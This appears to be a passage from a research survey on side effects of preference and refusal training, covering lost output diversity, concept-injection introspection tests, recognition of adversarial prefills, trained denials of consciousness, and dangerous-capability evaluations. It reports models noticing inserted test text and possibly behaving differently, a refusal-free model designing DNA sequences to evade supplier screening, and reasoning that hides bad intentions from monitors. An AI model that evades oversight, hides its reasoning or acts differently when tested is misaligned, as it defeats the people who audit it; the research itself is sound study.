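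| β | 45% of raters prefer B | 30% prefer B | 20% prefer B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 45% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 16% | 5.9% |
| 0.2 | 27% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 12% | 0.02% | 0.0001% |

With β at 0.1, always answering A raises the average reward by 0.42 and adds a penalty of only 0.07, which is too weak to keep B. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that without any penalty, the optimum never includes B.

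A larger β does not guarantee B a fair share either, because B's share also depends on the reference model. If the reference model gives B 1% of the time, the trained model gives it only 0.4% of the time, even when β is 1. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, where a strongly lopsided reference model leads training to discard the minority's answer. The paper reports this collapse in experiments on two small models.

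The calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum, that the reward model reproduces the raters' split exactly, and that the model chooses between two fixed answers without information about who is asking. Each assumption may be false for a deployed model. Training may stop well short of the optimum, and a reward model that learns from thousands of questions may miss the split on any one of them. Users often give hints about which answer suits them. Raters may also prefer a third answer that presents both views, and training would then favor that one.

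Raters can also reduce variety without disagreeing about anything. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that people prefer familiar text, an effect they call typicality bias. They measured typicality by the probability that a pretrained model gave to the text. In 6,874 pairs of answers rated equally correct, raters found the more typical answer more helpful. If the reward includes a typicality bonus of α × ln π_ref(y), the optimal policy raises the reference probability to the power 1 + α/β. With α and β both at 0.1, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. This bias could also work against a minority dialect, because a pretrained model gives it a lower probability.

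### Measured losses of diversity

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured diversity at each stage of training for Olmo 3, a family of open models. They generated 16 answers to each prompt and calculated how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

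| Model | Fine-tuning on example answers | Preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Most of the diversity loss came before preference optimization, so preference collapse cannot be the main cause here. The Think model lost the most during fine-tuning, probably because only two other models had written its example answers. The reinforcement learning used no KL penalty, which in theory should leave only the highest-scoring answers. Models trained only with this reinforcement learning still kept 93% of their diversity, perhaps because many different answers could earn the same reward. These models also solved far fewer math problems than the Think model.

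Some of the lost variety was wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among correct answers only, less than 10% of the loss remained on one set of programming problems, so nearly all of it came from removing wrong answers. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the loss remained.

The Think model's diversity fell by 78% on PRISM, a set of questions about values and controversial topics. These questions have no answer key, so the researchers could not tell whether any views had disappeared, or which ones. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) cites more direct evidence, an earlier finding that models trained with this kind of KL penalty may express only a limited range of political views.

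Different models may also give similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) asked 25 models to write a metaphor involving time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the experiment with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in only 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. The models also used many rarer metaphors. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested.

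Schaeffer and colleagues object mainly to the baseline in *Artificial Hivemind*, which compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which are bound to differ. They found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs with different ideas still counted as similar, simply because they answered the same prompt. Pairs in the original study passed the same threshold two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real. Neither study collected the human answers needed to tell whether the models are less varied than human writers.

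### Keeping less common answers

One remedy is to change what preference training maximizes. An objective that protects the worst-off group of raters learns a separate reward for each group and maximizes the lowest average reward among them. Another method, soft preference learning, comes from Slocum and colleagues. It splits the KL penalty into two parts, so that a new weight α controls how varied the answers are and β controls only how closely they follow the reference model. The optimum becomes

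$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,p(y)^{1/\alpha}$$

where p(y) is the share of raters who prefer y. With α equal to β, this is ordinary preference training. With α at 1, answers that start out equally likely appear in proportion to the raters' preferences.

The next table applies these objectives to the earlier example, in which 30% of raters prefer B and β is 0.1. For the last row, we assume each group gives its preferred answer a reward of 1 and the other answer a reward of 0.

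| Objective | How often B appears |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary preference training | 0.02% |
| Soft preference learning, α = 0.2 | 1.4% |
| Soft preference learning, α = 1 | 30% |
| Protecting the worst-off group | 50% |

Slocum and colleagues found that quality declined at high values of α and that a value between β and 1 worked best. In this example, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 still leaves the minority's answer very rare.

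Protecting the worst-off group has a different drawback. It gives B half of the answers no matter how small the group is, so 1% of raters would have as much influence as the other 99%. Developers must also identify the groups, and their choice could determine the result.

For filters, the training objective may matter less than the data. Kim and colleagues removed the dialect penalty by retraining a filter on equal amounts of each dialect. Most of the gain came from balancing the data, and little from minimizing the loss of the worst-performing group. But developers may not have enough labeled text in a minority dialect to do this.

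Fine-tuning can also adjust diversity directly. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), some models' outputs are more varied than the data they should match, and further fine-tuning can correct too much or too little variety. The developer still has to decide how much variety is right.

Users can get more variety without retraining by asking for several answers at once. *Verbalized Sampling* asks a model for five responses with a probability for each. In creative writing, this made diversity 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as asking for one response. The stated probabilities may not help much, because *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for a list without them usually works about as well.

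This shows that a model can still produce many answers that it rarely gives. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use cannot by themselves restore lost diversity, but they tested only turning off the model's reasoning, not asking for several answers. But lists take longer to read, their quality falls if they are too long, and most people will not think to request one. The probabilities may also reflect how often an answer appears in the training text, which can differ from how many people agree with it.

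### Views and errors

Some uncommon answers are wrong, so more variety is not always better. If 30% of raters prefer an answer with the wrong dose of a drug, a model whose answers match the split among raters will give the wrong dose 30% of the time.

In the dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons, and much of this was probably random error. Favoring the majority helps correct such errors. If each rater independently picks the better answer 70% of the time, a majority of 11 raters is right 92% of the time. But if people disagree because their values differ, asking more of them only measures the split more precisely.

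Developers could distinguish random errors from sincere views by asking the same raters again later, since the errors would often change and most sincere views would not. Developers could also give raters relevant information. When annotators learned that a tweet was probably in African American English (AAE), they became less likely to call it offensive, which suggests that some of the original labels were mistakes.

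Even on questions of fact, the most common answer can be wrong. Karouzos and colleagues tested models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Every model was less accurate when they took its most frequent answer out of 16 than when it answered once. For such questions, developers need to check answers against evidence instead of choosing the most frequent one.

On questions of value, such as religious ones, matching the raters' split may not help individual users much. A person who asks once gets one answer, so in the earlier example 70% of users would see only the majority's view. If each answer described both views, every user would see both, though someone would still have to decide which views to include.

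Dialect is a simpler case. If two sentences differ only in dialect, a filter that blocks one and allows the other has misclassified one of them.

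## Self-reports and other evidence about the model itself

Safety training can also affect what people learn about a model by questioning it. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) altered a language model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed anything. The model reported 10.8% of the alterations in its ordinary state and 63.8% after the researchers removed its refusal direction.

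Refusal training therefore seems to hide a signal that could help people understand the model. But the same study found that the model could not detect the alterations at all before post-training. In another experiment, removing the refusal direction made models' self-reports less informative.

### Concept injection

A model's statements about itself are weak evidence, because it may have learned to write them without any connection to what happens inside it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested for a connection with a method called concept injection:

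1. Choose a word, such as "bread". Record the model's internal activity just before it answers a request to talk about that word, and subtract the average activity for other words. The result is a direction that represents bread.
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its neural network and will do so on some trials.
3. On those trials, add the bread direction to the activity of one layer. On the others, add nothing.
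4. Ask the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

The model reads the same words whether or not a concept is injected, so only its internal activity can reveal the injection. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before it named the concept. Otherwise the model could have noticed that it was writing about bread, for example, and inferred the injection from that.

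Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. None of the released Claude models gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection. In one odd failure, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm. The models also described how the injected thoughts felt, but the experiment did not test whether those descriptions were accurate.

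### An ability that training both creates and hides

Macar and colleagues ran the same test with 500 concepts on open-weight models, mainly Gemma3-27B. They suspected that post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts, and that this habit carries over to questions about injected thoughts.

| Version of Gemma3-27B | Injections detected | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before post-training | about 40% | 42.3% |
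| After post-training | 10.8% | 0% |
| After post-training, without the refusal direction | 63.8% | 7.3% |

Without the refusal direction, the model also named the right concept on 24.1% of injected trials instead of 4.6%. Results were similar in four other models. The researchers also trained models to prefer answers that affirm having thoughts over answers that deny having them, and detection rose substantially.

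The first row covers the model before post-training. It said yes about as often without an injection as with one, so its answers did not indicate whether an injection had occurred. Post-training gave the model the ability to tell the two kinds of trial apart, but refusal then hid part of that ability.

To find out which stage creates the ability, Macar and colleagues tested an Olmo model whose developers had released a copy after each stage. They also trained their own versions. In the table, a negative number means the model reported injected thoughts more often when there were none than when there were some.

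| Training of the Olmo model | Detection rate minus false alarm rate |
| --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | −11.5 points |
| Fine-tuning, then preference optimization by the developers | +9.8 points |
| Fine-tuning, then preference optimization by the researchers | +14.4 points |
| Fine-tuning, then more fine-tuning on only the preferred answers | −13.5 points |
| Fine-tuning, then preference optimization with the preferences reversed | −21.8 points |
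| Preference optimization without any fine-tuning | +8.4 points |

The ability to detect injections seems to come from training that compares better answers with worse ones. Training on pairs from any single subject area produced some of this ability. Macar and colleagues did not find out why the training has this effect.

The researchers found part of the mechanism in Gemma. Some internal features, which they call gates, push the model to answer "no" by default. An injection activates many other features, each sensitive to a different kind of change, and together these switch the gates off. When the researchers reset the 200 strongest gates to their values from trials without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The gates they examined were much weaker or absent before post-training. These gates remained when the researchers removed the refusal direction, so the default "no"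 is at least partly separate from refusal.

Removing refusal may have made the model more likely to answer yes without making it better at telling injected trials from control trials. Suppose the model answers yes when an internal signal exceeds a threshold, and the signal follows a bell curve with a higher average on injected trials. The results without refusal then imply that the two averages are about 1.8 standard deviations apart. With the same gap, a threshold high enough to match the ordinary model's 10.8% detection rate would produce false alarms on about 0.1% of control trials, which a test with a few hundred control trials would probably record as zero.

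That reluctance can be useful. The ordinary model misses most injections, but its rare positive reports are more trustworthy. When half of the trials contain an injection, about 90% of the positive reports from the model without refusal are correct, but this falls to about 8% when only one trial in a hundred contains one. An auditor might prefer either model, depending on how many false alarms people have time to investigate.

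Training can also recover the signal without removing refusal. Macar and colleagues trained a single list of numbers that, when added to the model's activity, raised detection by about 75 percentage points on concepts absent from the training, with no false alarms. But this kind of training may weaken refusals. In an earlier study they cite, teaching a model to detect injections had this effect.

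Lindsey's results for Claude models trained to avoid refusals are mixed. Some older released models were reluctant to take part in the experiment, and their refusal-free versions did better. The refusal-free versions of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 detected injections significantly more often than they gave false alarms. Other refusal-free versions gave many false alarms. Their training also put less emphasis on honesty, so the absence of refusals may not be the only cause.

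A model's answer can also leave out information present in its internal activity. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a Qwen model while it processed an earlier part of a conversation, then stopped the injection before asking the model about them. The injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. But signs of detection appeared in the middle layers, peaked around layer 60 of 64 and faded sharply in the last few. When the prompt included a document explaining how such detection might work, the probability of "yes" after an injection rose to 39.9%, with a false alarm rate of 0.8%.

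This fading does not show that safety training was responsible. The remedy also did not work everywhere, since the same document cut a Llama model's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

### What a report of an injected thought means

Injecting a concept might simply make a model more likely to answer yes, a problem Ferrara (2026) discusses in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*. To check for this, Lindsey injected concepts while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers.

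*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) raises a harder objection. In Lindsey's experiment, "my activity was altered" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so correct answers cannot show which of the two a model is reporting. Singh et al. added trials in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept.

Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B both passed the original test but also frequently reported injected thoughts on these new trials. When the researchers let the models choose between an altered prompt, altered activity and neither, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly chose neither. Their reports may therefore reflect a general sensitivity to anything strange. An auditor could still use such reports to detect that something was wrong, but not to identify the cause.

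Singh and colleagues also argue that even perfect detection would not prove that a model monitors itself. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever total activity exceeded a threshold. The rule would depend on the model's internal state without representing that state as its own. They conclude that current evidence does not establish introspection in this strong sense.

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model's internal activity on one of nine sentences and asked the model to identify the sentence. Early in pretraining, a simple classifier could find the sentence from the model's activity 98.3% of the time, while the model answered at chance. The classifier did much better than chance even on a network with random weights. Identifying the sentence may therefore require only information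 that is very easy to extract, so a model that can do it may still be unable to explain its reasoning or goals.

By the end of pretraining, the model itself answered correctly 89.6% of the time. It had received no preference optimization, so Macar and colleagues' finding about the origin of the ability to notice *whether* something has changed may not extend to reporting *where*. The result also depends on which layer is altered, since accuracy fell to 37.7% when the researchers made the alteration a few layers later.

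A model's failure to report a state is also weak evidence that the state is absent. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes experiments that injected pain-related states into models. The states changed the models' behavior, and a classifier could still identify them where the model formed its answer. Yet the models hardly ever reported them more often than under matched control conditions, and the largest excess was 2.2 percentage points. After training, a model could name the states without error, so a lack of information doesn't explain its earlier failure to report them.

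Self-reports can also change for reasons unrelated to the task. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), describing a tool as one that "clears internal buffers" shifted what models reported about themselves. The description might have changed the models' internal state or only their words. Either way, the reports were not reliable evidence about the models' progress on the task.

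### Recognizing inserted answers

Removing refusal had the opposite effect in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim, 2026). An attacker can write the opening of a model's answer to a harmful request, and the model may then continue it instead of refusing. The researchers wrote such openings for ten open-weight models and afterward asked each one, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?"

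They measured recognition by how much more often a model claimed its own answers than answers with an inserted opening:

$$\Delta=P(\text{claims the answer}\mid\text{own answer})-P(\text{claims the answer}\mid\text{inserted opening})$$

Qwen3-14B did best, claiming as intended about 87% of its own answers and 13% of those with an inserted opening, a gap of 74 percentage points. On average, the ten models claimed about a quarter of the answers with inserted openings, and none recognized them reliably.

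After the researchers removed the refusal direction, the gap fell to within 6 points of zero in all six models. Removing random directions also narrowed the gap in four of the six, and in Qwen3-14B it did so by about as much. The evidence that refusal matters is clearest in Gemma-3-27B, where removing random directions left a gap of 17.6 points on average and removing the refusal direction left 2.4.

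The models' explanations suggest why refusal helps. When Llama models disowned an answer, about half of their explanations cited a policy violation, and Gemma models most often cited a failure of their safety protocols. The models may have been judging the text without access to how they had produced it. On these requests, a model's own answer was usually a refusal, so it could score well by claiming refusals and disowning harmful text. Two of the Qwen models showed almost no recognition when the inserted opening was harmless, which supports this interpretation. The Gemma models recognized harmless openings at least as well as harmful ones, so they must have used other clues.

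The test results also mean something different once a model has stopped refusing. If it willingly answers harmful requests, an inserted opening may resemble what it would have written anyway. The model is still wrong if it claims the opening as its own, but it no longer has the most obvious clue that the text was inserted.

Refusal training may make a model more likely to deny things about itself, which would explain the results of both this experiment and the one by Macar and colleagues. Such a denial is correct when someone has inserted a harmful answer but wrong when someone has injected a thought. Removing refusal would therefore make the model's reports less informative in the first case and more informative in the second. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

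Refusal cannot be the only source of a model's ability to recognize inserted text. In one of Lindsey's experiments, the inserted answer was the harmless word "bread". Opus 4.1 normally called it an accident, but it accepted the word as intentional when Lindsey injected the concept of bread into its internal activity before that answer. The text was the same in both cases, so the model's response depended on its earlier internal activity.

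Nguyen and colleagues also trained models to recognize inserted answers. Recognition improved in every model with at least 8 billion parameters, but most of the trained models also became easier to attack with inserted openings. The success rate of these attacks rose by as much as 28.6 percentage points. The training did not help models answer a differently worded question about whether someone had tampered with their response. The researchers recommend screening potentially harmful output with a separate filter instead of relying on the model's self-reports.

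Better recognition of inserted text is not always desirable, because evaluators often insert text to see how a model would behave in a rare situation, and a model that notices may behave differently. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that leading models distinguish inserted text from their own better than chance, sometimes from superficial clues such as style or formatting. It recommends measuring this ability in any test that relies on inserted text.

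### Claims of consciousness

Developers have good reasons to discourage a model from claiming to be conscious. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that such claims can reinforce some users' delusions, make people easier to manipulate and lead them to trust a model too much. True claims could cause these harms too. A confident claim would also mislead users about what people know, because nobody can currently check such claims reliably.

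A model's confident denial of consciousness has the same weakness. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced how two families of small models came to describe themselves, using 66 pretraining checkpoints and later copies of one family. Standard denials of consciousness were almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the much smaller set of example conversations that developers chose for fine-tuning. Preference optimization then suppressed other answers.

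Šekrst argues that a self-report is evidence only if it is about the model that produces it and depends on the state it describes. The reports she studied depended heavily on how she framed the question, and even on whether the prompt used the usual chat format. A trained denial of consciousness is therefore no better evidence than a trained claim of it. Her models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and she does not present the measurements as evidence about much larger ones.

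DeTure goes further in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), a study of trained denial in 115 models. He argues that if an employer had trained a worker to deny having opinions, people would trust the worker's other self-reports less. Šekrst does not accept that broader conclusion. Whether training on one subject distorts reports on others needs testing case by case. In the experiments on injected thoughts, for example, training models to affirm having thoughts made their reports of injections more accurate.

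A developer could also train this signal away directly. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), researchers asked language models to help with a plan to reward a fictional model for reporting no injected thought, whether or not there was one. This is a robustness objective applied to self-reports, and a model that always answered "no" would meet it perfectly. Claude refused far more often than the other models, mostly objecting that the trained model would give dishonest reports about itself and compromise the audit.

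Developers could take a narrower approach by training a model to explain that its consciousness is an unsettled question, without rewarding it for denying all internal states. They could then use concept injection to check whether the training had also changed its other self-reports.

### Minds in animals and machines

Training a model not to claim a mind may also affect its answers to users about other minds. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) compares three small open-weight models' answers to a questionnaire about minds with those of 500 people in the United States. The models and people rated, from 0 to 10, how far animals, natural things, technology and chatbots have mental qualities.

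Removing the refusal direction raised the models' mind-attribution scores for chatbots, animals, technology and natural things. Their scores for humans changed much less. The models also became more likely to express belief in God. The researchers conclude that safety training suppresses the attribution of minds well beyond chatbots.

Their July 2026 follow-up gives the average scores. It also tests a "consciousness" direction. Adding this direction to the same models' activity makes them more likely to claim to be conscious.

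| Subject | People | Ordinary models | Without the refusal direction | With the consciousness direction added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animals | 6.25 | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 |
| Chatbots | 2.57 | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 |
| Natural things, such as the ocean | 2.36 | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 |
| Technology, such as robots | 1.86 | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 |

The ordinary models were already close to people on every subject except animals. Removing the refusal direction brought them closer to people on animals but moved them much further away on the other three subjects. The strongest evidence of harm is therefore the low score for animals, since research gives reasons to take animal minds seriously. The study does not show whether the models gave worse answers to practical questions, such as how to reduce pain in farmed fish.

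The evidence on religious belief is less consistent. The March paper reports that removing the refusal direction raised the score for belief in God by 2.94 points. In the July paper, the score rose only from 4.58 to 4.81 on a scale from 1 to 6. Adding the consciousness direction raised it to 5.01 and also moved the models' answers to many other survey questions, including some about life after death, closer to people's answers. A model can be useful without sharing the average American's religious beliefs, but a strong bias against them could make it worse at discussing religion.

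In both papers, removing the refusal direction made no statistically significant difference to how well the models did on tests that require working out what someone else knows or believes. Kim and colleagues note that earlier models did get worse at such tests when researchers suppressed claims of consciousness, but that newer releases no longer showed the problem, so this side effect was avoidable.

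Removing the refusal direction may not exactly reverse safety training, so both papers also compared a Llama model's internal activity before and after its instruction training. After training, the direction for attributing minds had become opposed to the safety direction, while the direction for reasoning about other people's minds had not changed significantly relative to the safety direction. This comparison supports the conclusion that training caused the shift, but it covers only one model.

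### Tests of dangerous abilities

Refusals can also make a model look less capable than it is. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a task in which the model had to design genetic sequences that would get past the screening systems DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. The version OpenAI planned to release refused outright. A version without learned refusals set a new record, usually by finding a known method that works against one commercial system but would be inconvenient in practice. Evaluators who tested only the first version and counted its refusal as a failure would have concluded that the model could not do the task.

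The same problem affects ordinary exams. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 biology questions and answers 32 of the other 40 correctly. Counting refusals as wrong answers gives a score of 32%, while leaving them out gives 80%. In another assessment, SecureBio used "refusal-corrected" scores for comparison because two earlier models had refused between 35% and 90% of some test sets. Leaving out refusals can mislead too, since the refused questions may be harder or easier than the rest. Testing a version of the model that answers everything avoids having to guess how it would have done on those questions.

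Developers call such versions "helpful-only" models, and SecureBio calls them "railfree". Released models with fewer safeguards, such as Anthropic's Mythos, are different because they still refuse some requests. Anthropic's June 2026 system card, a document describing a model's safety tests, presents Mythos 5 as Fable 5 with the relevant safeguards lifted. Mythos 5.1 refuses malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models, according to its system card, which also discusses a helpful-only version for a test of running influence campaigns.

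Low scores matter because developers use these tests to decide how much protection a model needs. In its August 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI treats the updated models as highly capable in biology, chemistry and computer security, and bases their safeguards on that assessment. A model that appeared harmless only because it refused the test might get weaker safeguards, and an attacker who got past its refusals could use the abilities the test missed. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 66% of high-risk biology prompts after its limited release, so getting past a model's refusals may not be difficult.

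Results can also depend on who runs the test. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes training that lets the company make the model refuse more often for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. If an outside biologist's test questions triggered such a flag, the model might score lower than it would for another tester.

A refusal-free version is still an imperfect substitute for the released model. It cannot reveal knowledge that the developer has removed from both versions, and its different training may change more than its refusals, as the false alarms from some of Lindsey's Claude models suggest. Developers therefore need to test the refusal-free version to estimate what the model could do for an attacker who gets past its refusals, and the released version to find out what it does for ordinary users.

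Developers also monitor the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Penalizing bad intentions in that reasoning may teach the model to leave them out without changing what it does.
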